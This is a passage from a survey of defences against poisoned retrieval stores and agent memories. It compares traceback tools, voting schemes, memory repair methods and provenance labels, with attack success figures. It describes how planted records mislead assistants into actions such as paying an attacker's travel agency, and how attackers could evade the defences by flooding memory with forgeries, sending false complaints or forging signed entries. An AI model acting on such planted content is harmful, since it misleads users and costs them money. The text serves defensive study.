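The defence flags a memory if it scores above 0.7 or if a language model classifies it as irrelevant to the request. In a mock shop, these checks cut the attack's success rate from 82.3% to 8.3%, while cleaning the images alone cut it to 45.2%. When the attacker optimised for both checks, the success rate was 18.4%. With five memories, the checks took about 6.5 seconds per request, or 1.8 seconds when run in parallel.

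Since it removes one memory at a time, two similar planted images could probably hide each other. The threshold may also be too high for a travel anchor. Two plans that differ only in the agency's name would have very similar embeddings, so the score would be close to 0.

### Working back from a wrong answer

Traceback starts when someone notices a bad answer. Wang, Zou and colleagues built TracLLM for prompts with hundreds of texts, where Shapley values take too much computation. To find the five most influential of 200 texts, TracLLM divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits those in half, repeating until each group contains one text. It also averages only about the largest fifth of a text's measured effects, because a text often matters only in combination with certain others.

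In one test, TracLLM found 89% of the texts that PoisonedRAG had planted. It can also trace errors that no attacker caused, such as when Google's AI summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because of a joke on Reddit.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) returns to measuring attention because TracLLM takes more than 100 seconds per answer. Copies cause problems for attention, as they do for removal tests, because two texts that support the same answer split the attention between them. AttnTrace therefore measures attention on many random subsets of the texts, so that each copy sometimes appears without the other.

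On HotpotQA, 95% of the texts AttnTrace flagged were malicious, and it flagged 95% of the malicious texts. TracLLM scored 80% on both measures. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds and, according to the paper, withstood an attack optimised against it.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which searches the store, whereas TracLLM and AttnTrace search only the prompt. When a user reports a wrong answer, RAGForensics retrieves the top five texts for that question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce the reported answer. It removes those that are and repeats the search until it has five texts that pass. If the system still gives the same wrong answer, planted text probably didn't cause the error.

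In tests on 50 wrong answers per attack and question set, RAGForensics classified 97% to 100% of texts correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine ones. If five planted texts fill the first search, it needs at least ten model calls to clear one question of planted texts, which is little computation if complaints are occasional.

The team also tried two attacks designed to fool the judge. One added a line claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer, and the other inserted the correct answer itself. Accuracy stayed above 96%. But both attacks only added to existing texts, so they don't test how well RAGForensics would resist an attacker who rewrote the whole text.

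Another risk is that the judge is instructed to decide only whether the text supports the answer, and to ignore whether either is true. If someone reports a correct answer as wrong, RAGForensics would probably flag the genuine records behind it. An attacker could use false complaints to get genuine records deleted, so a person should check each complaint first.

RAGOrigin, described in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), also starts from a question and its wrong answer. It narrows the store to a few dozen candidates, gives each a responsibility score, and sets the cutoff separately for each case. An adaptive cutoff should help when the auditor doesn't know how many texts an attacker planted.

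### Answering from each record separately

Traceback works only after the harm is done, whereas RobustRAG limits in advance how much any one record can affect the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduces RobustRAG and calls its approach "isolate-then-aggregate". The system divides the retrieved passages into groups and gets an answer from each, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. It then combines the answers.

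In the keyword version, as Choudhary and colleagues describe it, each passage gets its own answer. The system keeps only the keywords that appear in more answers than the number of passages that might be planted, and writes the final answer from those. Here is a vote in which the defender allows for one planted record:

| Record | Answer from this record alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | Real agency |
| 2 | Real agency |
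| 3 (planted) | Attacker's agency |
| 4 | Don't know |
| 5 | Don't know |

A name needs at least two votes. The real agency has two and the attacker's has one, so only the real agency survives, however persuasive record 3 is. If the attacker replaces record 5 with a reworded copy, the attacker's agency also gets two votes and survives. The defender could allow for two planted records and require three votes, but then neither name would survive, and the system would fall back on all the keywords, including the attacker's.

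If at most m retrieved records are planted and a name needs m + 1 votes to pass, a false name that appears only in those records can't pass. The right name passes if at least m + 1 retrieved genuine records give it. Planted records may also push up to m genuine ones out of the results, so to be certain of passing, the right name needs support from 2m + 1 of the records retrieved before the attack.

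Even that doesn't determine the final answer. A wrong keyword that already appears in one genuine answer needs fewer planted votes to get through, and the model still has to write the answer from the keywords that remain. A guarantee for a question therefore has to cover every set of keywords the attacker could get through, and it holds only if the attacker plants no more records than the defender assumed.

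The loss in accuracy depends on the model. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests without an attack, the keyword version lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 81% to 58% on multiple-choice news questions and from 62% to 51% on real Google queries. GPT-4o lost only 1 to 6 percentage points on the same kinds of questions. The method also needs one model call per passage, so ten passages take about ten times as much computation.

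Answering from each passage separately works badly when a question needs facts from several passages. On HotpotQA, which contains many such questions, attacks still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time with the keyword version. Choudhary and colleagues explain that each genuine passage by itself leads to "I don't know", whereas a planted passage contains a complete answer. They call this a fundamental failure, but in their results the keyword version kept or improved accuracy on HotpotQA when there was no attack, possibly because the model answered from what it learned in training.

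The Attention-Variance Filter keeps the passages together, so the model can still combine them. Running it before the keyword vote cut attack success to an average of 1.2% and worked better than the keyword vote alone in all 18 settings tested.

### Consensus and repair in an agent's memory

An agent's memories often describe how it handled earlier tasks, so A-MemGuard checks whether related memories lead to the same reasoning. According to Lin and colleagues, it works out a separate line of reasoning from each memory it retrieves and treats disagreement as a sign of tampering. It then saves a lesson about each attack it detects.

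Like RobustRAG, A-MemGuard depends on genuine records outnumbering planted ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it works when an attacker plants few records but fails when the attacker floods the memory with consistent forgeries, which then become the consensus. The check also needs at least two records to compare, so the adapted version tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips it when there is only one, without counting that record as safe.

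Liu, Liang and colleagues describe DREAM, a method meant to repair the memory without deleting anything, in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (October 2026). DREAM gives each memory a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its similarity score by that weight. Between tasks, it adds random noise to each memory's embedding and calculates a health score from three parts: how close the noisy embedding stays to the original, whether it is closer to the original than to the average of the whole memory, and a measure the paper calls coherence. Memories with unusually low scores lose weight over repeated rounds, while those that have been useful in past tasks regain it.

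The table gives end-to-end success on an agent running GPT-5.4-mini. The first two tasks use hospital records, and StrategyQA is a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Attack and task | No defence | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100% | 65.2% | 2.1% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100% | 12.1% | 0% |
| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.7% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
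| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8% | 68.6% | 12.0% |

DREAM also took less than half as long as A-MemGuard to answer ten questions, and used 38% fewer tokens.

These are strong results, but it is hard to see why the method works. The coherence measure is

coherence = exp(2 × (similarity − 1))

where the similarity is the closeness of the noisy embedding to the original, which is already the first part of the score. Coherence therefore ranks memories in exactly the same order as the first part and can't separate planted ones any better, although the paper says it does. The tests of individual parts are also odd. On eICU, the attack succeeded 3.7% of the time with only the first part and 2.1% with only the second, but 77% with those two together. Something other than the paper's explanation probably accounts for part of the result.

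DREAM could also weaken genuine memories that the agent rarely needs. By the paper's formula and its hospital settings, an unsuspicious memory with a usefulness score of zero would keep only 2% of its weight after ten rounds:

exp(−0.4 × 10) = 0.02

In the paper's plots, genuine memories stay close to full weight, so they presumably started with higher usefulness scores. Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker who knew about the noise test could try to write memories that pass it. They consider this difficult and didn't try it.

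### Where a record came from

Provenance is a record of where a stored item came from and who or what caused it to be saved. A system can use it to limit an item's influence without judging the item's wording. For example, the system could use text from a web page to inform an answer but never to decide where to send a payment. A label such as "from a news article" would also expose planted lines like those that Gemini and DeepSeek saved as the user's own preferences.

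An entry's trust label has to survive rewriting. If an assistant merges a planted web note with something the user really said, the new note is in the assistant's own words and looks like any other summary. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that filters based on content can't distinguish such a note from a legitimate one. Its design gives each entry a signed trust label, keeps a history that an auditor can check for tampering, and links each note the agent writes to the entries it came from. A cautious system would give a merged note the trust level of its least trusted source.

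These links also help with clean-up, because an auditor who finds a planted record can follow them to every summary that used it. Lin and colleagues describe a similar feature in Zep, a memory system that stops returning a saved skill in searches if someone deletes the evidence behind it.

Provenance rules refer to labels and permissions rather than meaning, so developers can state them precisely enough to prove things about them. For instance, a proof-checking program could verify that no sequence of saves, merges and summaries in a model of the system lets web text authorise a payment. Such a proof would be a much firmer guarantee than a low attack rate in a test, but it would apply only if the real software matched the model and labelled text correctly.

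A correct label also doesn't make the content true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* notes that a signature proves only that an authorised component wrote the entry. An attacker who takes over a plugin with write permission can forge entries that carry valid signatures. Qian's attack needs no hijacking, because the altered images arrive through ordinary uploads with accurate provenance. Adding a provenance check to the shopping assistant reduced the attack's success rate only from 82.3% to 79.8%.

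### When only one record has the right answer

The main objection to capping influence is that a genuine record can be just as influential as a planted one. Suppose only one note in an assistant's memory records that the user is allergic to penicillin. When the user asks about treatment for an infection, that note should take most of the attention, and removing it should change the answer completely. It would also fail a vote, because no other note confirms it. A system that discarded it for any of these reasons could give dangerous advice.

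Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their filter assumes at least two genuine passages support the right answer, because a lone correct passage may attract so much attention that the filter removes it. They also say that if one record supports each side, nothing in the prompt can settle which is right. The assumption is reasonable for a web search that returns ten pages on a well-known subject, but it often fails for personal memories and internal documents, where people tend to write a fact down once.

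A low score doesn't prove that a record is safe, either. If an attacker plants two copies, removing one may not change the answer because the other remains. Several copies can also split the model's attention, so that each scores low. A planted record that only pushes the correct page out of the search results may have no direct influence on the model. A record can also have no effect on the auditor's test questions but still determine the answer to a different one.

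High influence is therefore a better reason to check a record than to delete it. The assistant could show the user the note behind its advice, with the source and date, or look for confirmation outside its memory. Checking matters most when the next step is hard to undo, such as booking a flight or sending money. PerMIT, another design that Lin and colleagues describe, requires confirmation of the exact value that a particular tool will use. A user who is asked to confirm the name of an unfamiliar travel agency would at least have a chance to notice it before paying.
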